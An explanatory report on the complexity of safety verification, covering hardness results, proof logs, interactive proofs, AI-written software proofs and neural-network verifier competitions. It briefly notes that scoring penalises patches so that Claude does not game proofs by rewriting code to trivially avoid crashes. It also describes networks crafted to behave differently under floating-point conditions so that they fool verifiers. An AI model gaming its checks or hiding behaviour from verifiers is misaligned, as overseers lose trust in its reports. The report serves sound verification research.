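With two labels, unique games include Max-Cut. Suppose a network of radio transmitters has two channels, and each pair of interfering neighbours should use different ones. A perfect plan is easy to find if one exists, because the first transmitter's channel determines its neighbours' channels, which in turn determine their neighbours' channels.

If the best plan separates 99% of the pairs, an algorithm by Michel Goemans and David Williamson (1995) finds one that separates at least about 93.6% on average. In *Improved NP-inapproximability for 2-variable linear equations* (2016), Håstad, Huang and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find a plan that leaves fewer than 1.375 times the minimum number of pairs unseparated, which here means separating more than about 98.6%.

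The theorem closes the gap between 93.6% and 98.6%. Khot and three colleagues had proved that if the conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to do noticeably better than Goemans and Williamson's algorithm. *OpenAI Math Collection* also includes a direct proof for Max-Cut, without unique games, that it is NP-hard to guarantee over all networks more than about 87.8% of the best possible number of separated pairs.

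The theorem also strengthens results for problems in which zero error was already hard. *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT* (Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumed the conjecture and showed that, for formulas with up to five literals per clause, no polynomial-time algorithm can always satisfy at least 0.8742 times the largest possible number of clauses. Now that the conjecture is proved, this result assumes only that P and NP are different.

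### Linear classifiers with wrong labels

A linear classifier adds up its inputs with fixed weights and compares the sum with a cut-off. Suppose a controller has two sensors and should stop a machine when

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 > b.$$

The training data labels (0,1) and (1,0) as "stop" and (0,0) and (1,1) as "go". A perfect classifier would need $w_2 > b$, $w_1 > b$, $0 \le b$ and $w_1 + w_2 \le b$. The first three inequalities give $w_1 + w_2 > 2b \ge b$, which contradicts the fourth. Any three of the examples are easy to classify correctly, so the contradiction again doesn't show which label is wrong.

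With any number of sensors and examples, linear programming finds weights that fit every label, or shows that none exist, in polynomial time. In 2006, Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra, and independently Vitaly Feldman and colleagues, proved that wrong labels make the problem NP-hard, even if some linear classifier fits 99% of the examples and the goal is only to find one that fits 51%.

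Here too, checking one fixed classifier against the examples takes a single pass. The theorem applies only to learners that must output a linear classifier, not to those that may use a neural network. It also places no restriction on which labels are wrong. If instead each label is wrong independently with the same probability below 1/2, polynomial-time algorithms can learn a nearly optimal linear classifier, although the similar problem for equations modulo 2 still seems hard.

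### Systems that act by chance

A Markov chain models a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Suppose a press has a hand sensor. In each cycle of normal operation, the sensor fails with probability 1%, the shift ends with probability 20%, and otherwise nothing changes. In each cycle while the sensor isn't working, an injury occurs with probability 10%, and otherwise the sensor starts working again.

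Checking whether the probability of an injury is zero only requires knowing which transitions are possible. The press can go from normal operation to a failed sensor and from there to an injury, so the probability is above zero. Changing the 10% transition probability to one in a billion would not affect this answer.

To find the exact probability, let $x$ be the chance of an injury before the shift ends, starting from normal operation, and $y$ the chance starting with a failed sensor. Then

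$$x = 0.79x + 0.01y, \qquad y = 0.9x + 0.1,$$

which gives $x = 1/201$, or about 0.5%. For a chain with more states, there is one equation per state, and solving them still takes polynomial time. The threshold question is therefore also easy, even without a gap. Markov chains don't show a reversal, although following possible transitions takes less work than solving equations.

The same is true if someone can influence the system and sees its current state before each move. Linear programming then finds the highest probability of failure that this person can cause. But these methods need a list of all the states, and a program with 100 bits of memory can have $2^{100}$ of them. Even deciding whether failure is possible is PSPACE-complete for programs in general.

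The reversal appears when the person must choose the whole sequence of inputs in advance, without seeing the states. The model is then a probabilistic automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states in which each input determines the probabilities of the next move. Whether any sequence can cause a failure is still easy to decide, because the checker only has to mark every state that the automaton could reach. But Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 2003, building on work by Condon and Richard Lipton, that no algorithm can always distinguish these two cases:

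- Some input sequence makes the automaton fail with probability above 99%.
- Every input sequence makes it fail with probability below 1%.

The proof uses simple computers whose memory consists of two counters. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a computer halts. The input sequence is supposed to be a complete record of a halting run, with each counter value written as a row of identical symbols. The automaton must check that the values in successive steps match, but it can't count long rows because it has a fixed number of states.

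Random choices get around this limit, by a method due to Rūsiņš Freivalds. To compare a row of $n$ symbols with a row of $m$, the automaton runs two lotteries. In lottery B, it tosses one coin for every symbol in both rows and wins if all land heads. In lottery A, it picks one of the rows at random, tosses two coins for each symbol in that row, and again wins if all land heads. The chances of winning are

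$$A = \frac{2^{-2n} + 2^{-2m}}{2}, \qquad B = 2^{-(n+m)}.$$

The automaton is equally likely to win lotteries A and B if the rows have the same length. Otherwise it is at least 1.25 times as likely to win A as B, and using 11 times as many coins raises this minimum to 1,024. In a record with many comparisons, the automaton wins a lottery only if it wins that lottery in every comparison. The chances multiply, so a single pair of rows with different lengths still makes A at least 1,024 times as likely as B.

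Wins are extremely rare, so the input sequence repeats the record many times. The automaton ignores rounds in which both lotteries win or neither does. If A wins seven of the remaining rounds in a row, the automaton treats this as a sign of a false record and stops safely. If B wins one before then, it fails. With a correct record, A wins seven in a row with probability 1/128, so a long enough sequence makes the automaton fail more than 99% of the time. If the computer never halts, every record contains a mistake, and the automaton fails less than 1% of the time. Distinguishing these two cases would therefore decide whether the computer halts.

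The difficulty again comes from the search over input sequences. For a given sequence, the checker can compute the probability of failure by updating the probability of each state after every input. If the sequence has a maximum length, the checker can try all sequences, so the question is decidable, although it may take exponential time.

### What one exception changes

For equations, labels and linear classifiers, the exact method assumes that every constraint is correct and combines constraints to derive new facts. If any constraint may be wrong, the facts derived from them may be wrong too. A checker can still handle a fixed number of exceptions, $k$, by leaving out each set of $k$ constraints in turn, which takes at most $m^k$ attempts for a list of $m$ constraints. With a tolerance of 1%, $k$ grows with $m$, so this search becomes unmanageable for long lists.

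A tolerance also makes probabilistic automata harder to check. A checker can decide whether failure is possible by marking each reachable state once. To decide whether failure is more likely than the tolerance allows, it must also track the probability of each state, and longer input sequences can keep producing new combinations of probabilities.

Zero error isn't easy to check for every set of constraints, because sometimes fixing one value determines too little about the others. In a 3-SAT clause, making one literal true leaves the other two free. In Label Cover, a generalisation of unique games, several labels of one object can match the same label of another. Knowing the second object's label can therefore leave several options for the first, and these options multiply with each further step. For Label Cover, it is NP-hard even to distinguish instances in which all the constraints can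 hold at once from those in which almost none can. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) considers the case in which four labels of one object match each label of the other.

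## Can a supplied proof make the check cheap?

Checking a proof often takes far less computation than finding one. With the right proof, a short program can confirm that a system never fails. If the program can question a powerful prover, it can confirm the exact number of unsafe inputs. But in the worst case, producing the proof or answering the questions is as hard as the original check.

### Proofs of failure and proofs of safety

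One unsafe input proves that a system can fail, but a proof of safety must cover every input. Large systems have too many inputs to list a test result for each, so a usable proof must deal with large groups of inputs at once. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that checking such a proof takes a more complicated program.

If every safe system had a short, quickly checked proof of its safety, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Assuming the two classes differ implies only that no polynomial limits the length of the proofs. *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) states that the proofs must then be exponentially long in the worst case. The new algorithms for 3-SAT rule this out, because a record of such an algorithm's run proves that a formula has no solution, and the record is less than exponentially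 long.

### Logs from SAT solvers

When a SAT solver finds no solution, it can print a log of the clauses it derived. The log ends with the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives a small example with four clauses:

1. $x$ OR $y$
2. $x$ OR NOT $y$
3. NOT $x$ OR $y$
4. NOT $x$ OR NOT $y$

Step 5 of the log adds the clause $x$ and cites clauses 1 and 2. If $x$ were false, clause 1 would force $y$ to be true, and clause 2 would then fail. Step 6 adds the empty clause and cites 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes $x$ true, clause 3 then makes $y$ true, and clause 4 fails.

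This log is in the LRAT format, which lists the clauses to use at each step. The older DRAT format leaves them out, so the checker has to search for them, which can take much longer. *SATisfying the High School Identities but not Wilkie's Identity* (2026) used SAT solvers to look for small number systems that obey the usual school rules of arithmetic but break one further identity. For systems with 11 elements, checking the DRAT proof would have taken more than 50 days. Checking an LRAT proof from a different solver took 50 minutes, less time than the solving itself.

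Proof size is still a problem. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to prove that any two-colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to 7825 contains three numbers of the same colour with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) shortens proofs by stating a repeated argument once, as a lemma with parameters, and a separate tool can expand the result into an ordinary DRAT proof.

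The solver's method also limits how short its proofs can be. Most solvers derive clauses by resolution, which combines a clause containing a variable with one containing its negation. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that $n + 1$ pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only $n$ holes. DRAT and LRAT also allow steps that introduce new variables, which make a polynomial-length proof possible.

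### Proof trees for neural networks

Some neural network verifiers also produce proofs. Consider a network that reads one number $x$ between −1 and 1 and outputs

$$y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x,$$

and suppose an output of 2 or more is unsafe. The verifier splits the problem in two. If the unit is active, $y = x$; if it is inactive, $y = -x$. Both cases contradict $y \ge 2$. In the active case, subtracting $x \le 1$ from $y \ge 2$ gives $y - x \ge 1$, although $y - x$ is 0.

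The proof is a tree with one branch per case. Each leaf holds multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction. The Farkas lemma guarantees that these multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other. The checker only has to multiply, add, and confirm that the tree covers all cases. But *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of units.

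To avoid splits, a verifier also derives tighter bounds on individual units, each with its own proof vector. Many of these turn out to be unnecessary. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, traced which bounds each contradiction depends on and removed the rest. These are their averages for the verifier Marabou, with times in seconds:

| Networks | Proof vectors | After removal | Solving time | Checking time | After removal |
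|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone collision avoidance | 302,021 | 52,890 | 266 | 66 | 7.8 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 163,592 | 51,284 | 87 | 14 | 2.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,278 | 1,633 | 266 |
| Text classification | 55,067 | 10,119 | 15 | 5.9 | 0.96 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

For the digit networks, the original proofs took longer to check than to find. On the drone networks, which have only 300 hidden units, proof production used up its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of 180 queries. Removing unneeded bounds during proof production eliminated these failures, though 29 queries then hit the five-hour limit.

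A mature verifier is too complex to prove correct, so *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving only the correctness of the much smaller program that checks the verifier's certificates. *TorchLean* (2026) follows the same approach, treating outside solvers as untrusted and testing their certificates with a small checker. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* notes that verifiers with probabilistic guarantees, which bound an error rate above zero, lack such certificates, and that producing them would require formal libraries for probability theory.

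### Confirming a count by asking questions

An exact count of unsafe inputs would settle even the threshold question, but there are often too many of them to list as a proof. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed how a weak verifier can use the sum-check protocol to confirm the count by questioning a powerful, untrusted prover.

The verifier first turns the safety violation into a polynomial, replacing NOT $a$ by $1 - a$, AND by multiplication, and $a$ OR $b$ by $1 - (1-a)(1-b)$. The faulty press moves with a hand present when $s$ AND ($g$ OR NOT $h$) AND $h$ is true, which becomes

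$$f(g,s,h) = s\,\bigl(1 - h(1-g)\bigr)\,h.$$

This is 1 at (1,1,1) and 0 at the other seven inputs, so its sum over all eight is the number of unsafe inputs. The prover claims the sum is 1. All arithmetic is modulo 101, a prime larger than any possible count.

In the first round, the prover leaves $g$ open as an unknown $X$, sums $f$ over all settings of $s$ and $h$, and sends the resulting polynomial, which is just $X$. The verifier checks that its values at $X = 0$ and $X = 1$ add up to the claimed 1. It then picks a random value for $g$, say 5. The prover must now defend the claim that the sum over $s$ and $h$ with $g = 5$ is 5. The other two rounds treat $s$ and $h$ in the same way:

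| Round | Prover sends | Values at 0 and 1 | Random choice | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $X$ | 0 + 1 = 1 | $g = 5$ | 5 |
| 2 | $5X$ | 0 + 5 = 5 | $s = 7$ | 35 |
| 3 | $28X^2 + 7X$ | 0 + 35 = 35 | $h = 3$ | 273, or 71 modulo 101 |

At the end, the verifier computes $f(5,7,3)$ itself and gets 7 × 13 × 3 = 273. This matches the last claim, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that there are no unsafe inputs. The true polynomial $X$ would fail the first check, because 0 + 1 isn't 0, so the prover has to send another polynomial, perhaps the constant 0. That agrees with $X$ only at 0, so the prover is left with another false claim unless the verifier picks $g = 0$. The same happens with $s$. In the last round the polynomials have degree 2 and can agree at two points. Over all the rounds, the verifier accepts the false claim with probability at most 4/101, or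 less than 2 in $10^{18}$ with the prime $2^{61} - 1$.

The verifier's choices must be random, because a prover that knew the verifier would pick $g = 0$ could lie in round 1 and answer truthfully afterwards. Without randomness, interaction adds nothing, because the prover can work out every question in advance and write down the whole conversation as an ordinary proof.

For a system with 100 input bits and a violation written as a short formula, the verifier needs 100 rounds and one evaluation of $f$. If the system is a circuit that reuses intermediate results, the degree of $f$ may become too large. The verifier can then use the longer formula with one variable per gate, which has the same number of solutions. The verifier must know how the system is built, because running the system on 0s and 1s doesn't give the value of $f$ at a point such as (5,7,3).

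The prover's work remains enormous. Computing the first polynomial by brute force means summing over $2^{99}$ settings of the other bits, and a fast general method is unlikely because counting unsafe inputs is #P-hard. The prover has to do this work even if it knows that the count is 0, because it must also sum values that correspond to no real input, and these can be nonzero. For example, the condition "$g$ AND NOT $g$" never holds, but its polynomial $g(1-g)$ equals −20 at $g = 5$.

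Adi Shamir soon extended the method to all of PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. *iSMC* (2026) builds interactive proofs into a model checker, a tool that tests whether a system can reach a forbidden state.

### Spot checks on a rewritten proof

A verifier may also not need to read a long proof in full. In an ordinary proof, one false step among a million can invalidate the argument, and a few random checks would probably miss it. The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs") shows how to rewrite a proof so that a false one is wrong in a constant fraction of places.

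The earlier example of four linear equations modulo 2 shows the idea:

$$v + x + y = 1, \quad v + w + y = 0, \quad v + w + z = 1, \quad v + x + z = 1.$$

Suppose a prover claims that setting $x$ and $z$ to 1 and the other variables to 0 solves all the equations, but the last equation fails. The verifier asks for a table with 32 entries, one for the sum of each subset of the five variables, instead of the five values.

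The verifier then flips a coin for each equation to decide whether to include it, and adds up the chosen ones. If it picks the first and last, the sum is $y + z = 0$. The table entry for $y + z$ is 1, so the verifier has found the error by reading one bit. It succeeds whenever it includes the broken equation, which happens half the time, even if only one equation in a million is broken.

The prover might send a table that doesn't come from any assignment. The verifier can catch this with Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's self-test for linear functions, which reads three entries at a time. If the table has only a few mistakes, the verifier can use their self-correction method to read entries reliably.

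Linear equations are easy to solve anyway, and the table grows exponentially with the number of variables. The same method works for NP-complete problems if it uses quadratic equations and an even longer table. The full theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and four colleagues completed in 1992, reduces the length to a polynomial in the length of the original proof. The verifier reads a fixed number of bits, accepts every correct proof, and rejects any proof offered for a false statement at least half the time. Repeating the check twenty times reduces the chance of accepting a false statement to about one in a million.

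Random tests of a system find only common errors, while spot checks of a rewritten proof catch even a single false step. However, rewriting the proof doesn't change the system's error rate, and it makes the proof longer. A safe system with no short ordinary proof of its safety therefore still has no short proof after rewriting. The prover must also be unable to alter the proof after seeing which bits the verifier will read, so in practice the prover first sends a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole proof.

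### Models that prove their own answers

Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff brought interactive proofs to machine learning in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021). The aim is to confirm that an untrusted learner has found a good rule, with less data than learning it would take. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) defines one version, in which the verifier sees random labelled examples while the prover may ask for the label of any input. With high probability, the verifier must end up with a rule whose error rate is at most

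$$\alpha \cdot \mathrm{opt} + \varepsilon,$$

where opt is the lowest error rate of any rule in a chosen class. If the best rule errs on 3% of inputs, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the verifier gets a rule that errs on at most 4%. This is a guarantee with a tolerance, so it doesn't protect any particular input.

Self-proving models, which Noga Amit and colleagues introduced in 2024, prove each answer separately. One of their tasks was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53, which the model can prove by supplying the equation 53 = 212 − 159. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, so none can be larger than 53. For the wrong answer 1, no such equation exists, because adding or subtracting multiples of 212 and 159 always gives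 a multiple of 53.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that the verifier must not accept a wrong answer from any prover, while the model's ability to convince the verifier is averaged over a distribution of inputs. No wrong divisor passes the check on any input, including one that an adversary picks. But a model that proves 99% of its answers on random pairs might prove none of them on the adversary's pairs. Measuring the rate of proved answers is itself an error-rate check with a tolerance, and 300 proved answers in a row show at 95% confidence that the rate is above 99%.

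A system that acts only on proved answers therefore refuses to act where it would otherwise have made an error. This works for a press, which can stay still when it has no proof, but not for an aircraft that has to keep flying. The approach also needs a task for which someone can write a verifier.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier as well, which could extend the method to tasks that have no hand-written verifier. But a trained verifier may make errors, so its design no longer guarantees soundness on every input. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses a human as the verifier and bounds the effect of the human's mistakes.

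*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) returns to statistical claims about a whole model. An honest prover needs only on the order of $1/g^2$ evaluations for a gap of $g$, so the model's owner can produce the proof without special training. The method also allows the owner and the verifier to get different results on some inputs.

### AI-written proofs about software

Producing the proof was long the most labor-intensive step for ordinary software. The seL4 operating-system kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's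 No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The proofs start from fuzz tests, small programs that developers already use to feed a library random data and look for crashes. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that compiles a library and its fuzz test into one program and automatically generates the theorem that this program never crashes. Claude then writes a proof in the language Rocq, and Rocq's small core program checks every step. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the patched version. The scoring penalises patches to discourage Claude from rewriting programs so that they trivially can't crash.

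The theorem states that, for each of 239 entry points, the program terminates normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, with no memory-safety error or failed assertion. The theorem applies to a mathematical model of a single-threaded, statically linked program running under Linux on a RISC-V processor with a fixed memory budget. It covers every memory layout and operating-system response in that model.

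This is a zero-error guarantee over more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs, which no amount of testing could give. It is compatible with coNP-completeness because programmers write code that works for reasons that can be written as a proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a typical proof has about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction, and that the proofs total about 180 million lines. Anthropic is also publishing specifications that it couldn't prove.

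The proofs cover only what the fuzz tests do. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads data in chunks. Its fuzz test opens a stream, reads once and closes it, which never crashes. But if a user reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end. A correct proof about the test would miss this bug. They have also written and released broader tests for 29 libraries as challenges for AI provers. These tests try every legal sequence of calls, and proofs about them are harder because the library's state carries over from one call to the next. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) likewise argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing what to prove.

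Some 2026 proofs establish more than the absence of crashes. Lean (2026), the project behind the Lean proof language, reports that an AI converted the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original if the data fits within the output limit. Proofs can also use a processor model closer to common hardware. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that AI models wrote with expert guidance. It covers a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers.

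All these guarantees depend on the proof checker and the software underneath it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let it accept a bogus proof a few lines long. Lean's developers host independent checkers so that a proof doesn't have to rely on a single one. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* reports about 106 million fuzz runs on a compression library written in Lean. The main bug was in the C code that runs Lean programs, where a 156-byte ZIP file could cause a buffer overflow.

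A checker can come with its own proof of soundness, as *Keel* (2026) does. Keel checks small programs that carry their own proofs before the Linux kernel runs them. Its developers tested it and another checker on about 64 million altered certificates. Keel never crashed, but the tests exposed at least five bugs in the other checker. The tests still had a purpose for Keel because its soundness proof assumes that the compiler and the real memory behave as modeled.

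## How far do verification tools for neural networks get?

The best tool in the 2026 competition for neural network verifiers solved 94% of the problems, on networks with up to 138 million parameters (weights and biases). Most of the problems covered a tiny region around one input, or a network with only a few inputs. Tools that bound an error rate instead of ruling out errors have mostly handled smaller networks, and there is little evidence that allowing a tolerance makes them faster.

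### Branch and bound on two units

Most leading verifiers use a method called branch and bound. Suppose a controller reads two sensor values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1, and sets the speed of a press to

$$v = \mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b), \qquad a = x_1 + x_2, \quad b = x_1 - x_2.$$

A speed above 2.5 is unsafe. The highest speed the controller ever sets is 2, but the verifier has to prove that the speed stays below the limit.

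The verifier first bounds the output by replacing each ReLU with a straight line that never falls below it. Both $a$ and $b$ lie between −2 and 2, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ is at most $(a+2)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ is at most $(b+2)/2$. Adding these gives $v \le x_1 + 2$, and this bound can be as high as 3. That is over the limit, so the verifier runs the controller on an input where the bound reaches 3, such as (1, 0). The real speed there is only 2, so this was a false alarm.

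The verifier then branches by splitting the first unit into an active case ($a \ge 0$), where the unit outputs $a$, and an inactive case ($a < 0$), where it outputs 0. Neither case needs the loose line for $a$. The verifier bounds each case separately and splits again if a bound is still too high.

| Case | Upper bound on $v$ | Highest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | $x_1 + 2$ | 3 | False alarm, split $a$ |
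| $a \ge 0$ | $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1$ | 3 | False alarm, split $b$ |
| $a < 0$ | $(b + 2)/2$ | 2 | Safe |
| $a \ge 0$ and $b \ge 0$ | $2x_1$ | 2 | Safe |
| $a \ge 0$ and $b < 0$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | Safe |

The bounding step makes the method sound. The lines never fall below the true output and the cases cover every input, so if every case is safe, the controller is safe. The splitting step makes the method complete. Once the verifier has fixed every unit as active or inactive, the network is linear, and linear programming finds its exact maximum in each case. Because the number of cases is finite, the search always ends with a proof or a real unsafe input.

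Splitting also causes the exponential running time. If the bounds leave $k$ units undecided, the tree can have $2^k$ leaves, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units. In practice, the bounds determine the sign of many units without a split. But the zero-error question is coNP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

The order in which a verifier visits the cases can save a lot of time if the network is unsafe. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that first visits the cases that look most likely to contain an unsafe input, judging by how far the bound broke the limit and how many splits the verifier has already made. On 552 problems with small image classifiers, it was up to 24.7 times as fast as existing tools. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order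 Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version by some of the same researchers, which adds some randomness to the search and was up to 80 times as fast. This second method helped most on unsafe networks. To prove a network safe, a verifier has to deal with every case in the tree, whatever the order.

### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In 2025, eight teams took part, with 16 sets of problems in the main track and nine in a second track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools, with 24 sets in the main track and six in the second (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP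 2026)*).

The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a region of inputs, a property and a time limit. The time limits averaged 141 seconds, ranging from 20 seconds for some sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest network. Each tool ran on a single rented machine, usually with one graphics processor.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 problems safe (58.8%) and found unsafe inputs for 1,182 (35.0%). It left 208 unsolved (6.2%) and got one wrong. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems and got none wrong. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

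These are some of the winner's results:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Encoded logical formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
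| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of difficulty. The winner solved every problem on VGG-16, where the region sometimes allows changes to only a single pixel, but failed on 77 of 200 problems with transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty depends more on how many units remain undecided over the region and how tightly a verifier can bound the network's other operations. For example, the transformers include a softmax, which is harder to bound than a ReLU.

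The encoded formulas are random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, translated into ReLU networks that closely resemble those used to prove the zero-error question hard. Four tools solved all 100 of them, with a limit of about 100 seconds each. Random formulas of this size are easy for modern solvers, so their success doesn't contradict the worst-case hardness results. It does show that a coNP-complete problem can have many easy instances.

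One entry, SuperSimple, searches for unsafe inputs and bounds the output but never splits, so its results give a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. It found 1,007 unsafe networks, 85% as many as the winner, but proved only 544 problems safe, 27% as many. (It also ran without a graphics processor, and 14 of its answers were wrong.) Unsafe inputs in these problems are thus mostly easy to find, and splitting matters mainly for the proofs.

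More time doesn't always help much. Before the competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems with image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, with up to 1,000 seconds for each problem. About 5% still timed out, and 14% did for one wide network.

### How much the proofs cover

In most of the image problems, the task is to determine whether a classification stays the same when every pixel may change slightly. For the small transformers, each of the 3,072 colour values can move by at most 1/255 of its range in either direction. Such a region contains about one in $10^{6468}$ of all possible images. Proving that the classifier is stable there does not establish how it behaves on the rest of the input space.

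Proving a property for all inputs is feasible when a network has few input variables. The lattice networks, with up to 67 million parameters, had to satisfy their property on a whole square of inputs. Another set of problems involved safety certificates for controllers with two to six state variables, and the winner solved all 12 over the entire state space.

Current language models are far larger than any network in the competition. The leading developers no longer publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, an open model that Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the small transformers. Those transformers have only two or three layers and simplified components, and they classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes scaling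 verification beyond a few million units as an open challenge.

The scores probably also include some wrong proofs that nobody detected. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they treat a "safe" verdict as correct unless another tool finds a valid unsafe input. The tool ACT declared all 200 transformer problems safe, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks. It gave ten wrong answers on other problem sets. The people who proposed the transformer problems had removed most images on which an attack succeeds, and they warn that the set may not expose an unsound verifier.

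One set of problems in the competition tests directly for wrong answers by hiding unsafe inputs where standard attacks don't find them. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, gave eight wrong answers on the set's 60 problems, and the winner made its only mistake on the same set. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs of safety as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Proofs about real numbers

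Most verifiers prove statements about exact real numbers, whereas deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. A property that a verifier has proved may therefore not hold when the network runs on a computer.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a simple example. In exact arithmetic,

$$s = (2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 1.$$

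In 32-bit single precision, $2^{24} + 1$ has one binary digit too many, so the computer rounds it to $2^{24}$ and $s$ is 0. In double precision, $s$ is 1.

An attacker could use this to sabotage the press controller by adding the term $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s)$ to the speed. In exact arithmetic this term is 0, and a verifier that computes exactly certifies that the speed never exceeds 2.5. On single-precision hardware the term is 3, so the press exceeds the limit on every input.

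The order of operations can also change the result. In double precision, with rounding downwards, a computer working from left to right evaluates $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ as 0 but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ as 1. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier the researchers tested gave wrong results on these networks.

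Numerical error can also affect networks that were not designed to exploit it. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents an efficient way to find inputs that break a property a verifier has supposedly proved, and the method succeeded against two verifiers. VNN-COMP's organisers told participants in the 2025 competition that some of the unsafe inputs submitted by tools were unsafe on one machine but safe on another. The organisers computed the results with and without a small numerical tolerance, which swapped fifth and sixth place.

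The organisers changed the competition rules for 2026. An input submitted as a counterexample must now lie exactly within the allowed region, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that submitted the input still gets its points, but the input doesn't count as evidence against a tool that declared the network safe. This makes the scoring reproducible, though a borderline input could still behave differently on other hardware.

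A verifier can avoid the problem by modelling the deployed arithmetic bit by bit. In theory, this need not make verification harder. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* proves that finding an unsafe input stays NP-complete when the precision is fixed, even for properties about individual bits. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) had shown that such checks can be PSPACE-hard. The later paper attributes this to the richer language for writing properties. It also distinguishes networks stored at a fixed precision from problems that give the network and the precision as separate inputs. In the second kind, a short description can specify very large numbers. For example, a width of 1,000,000 bits takes only seven digits to write.

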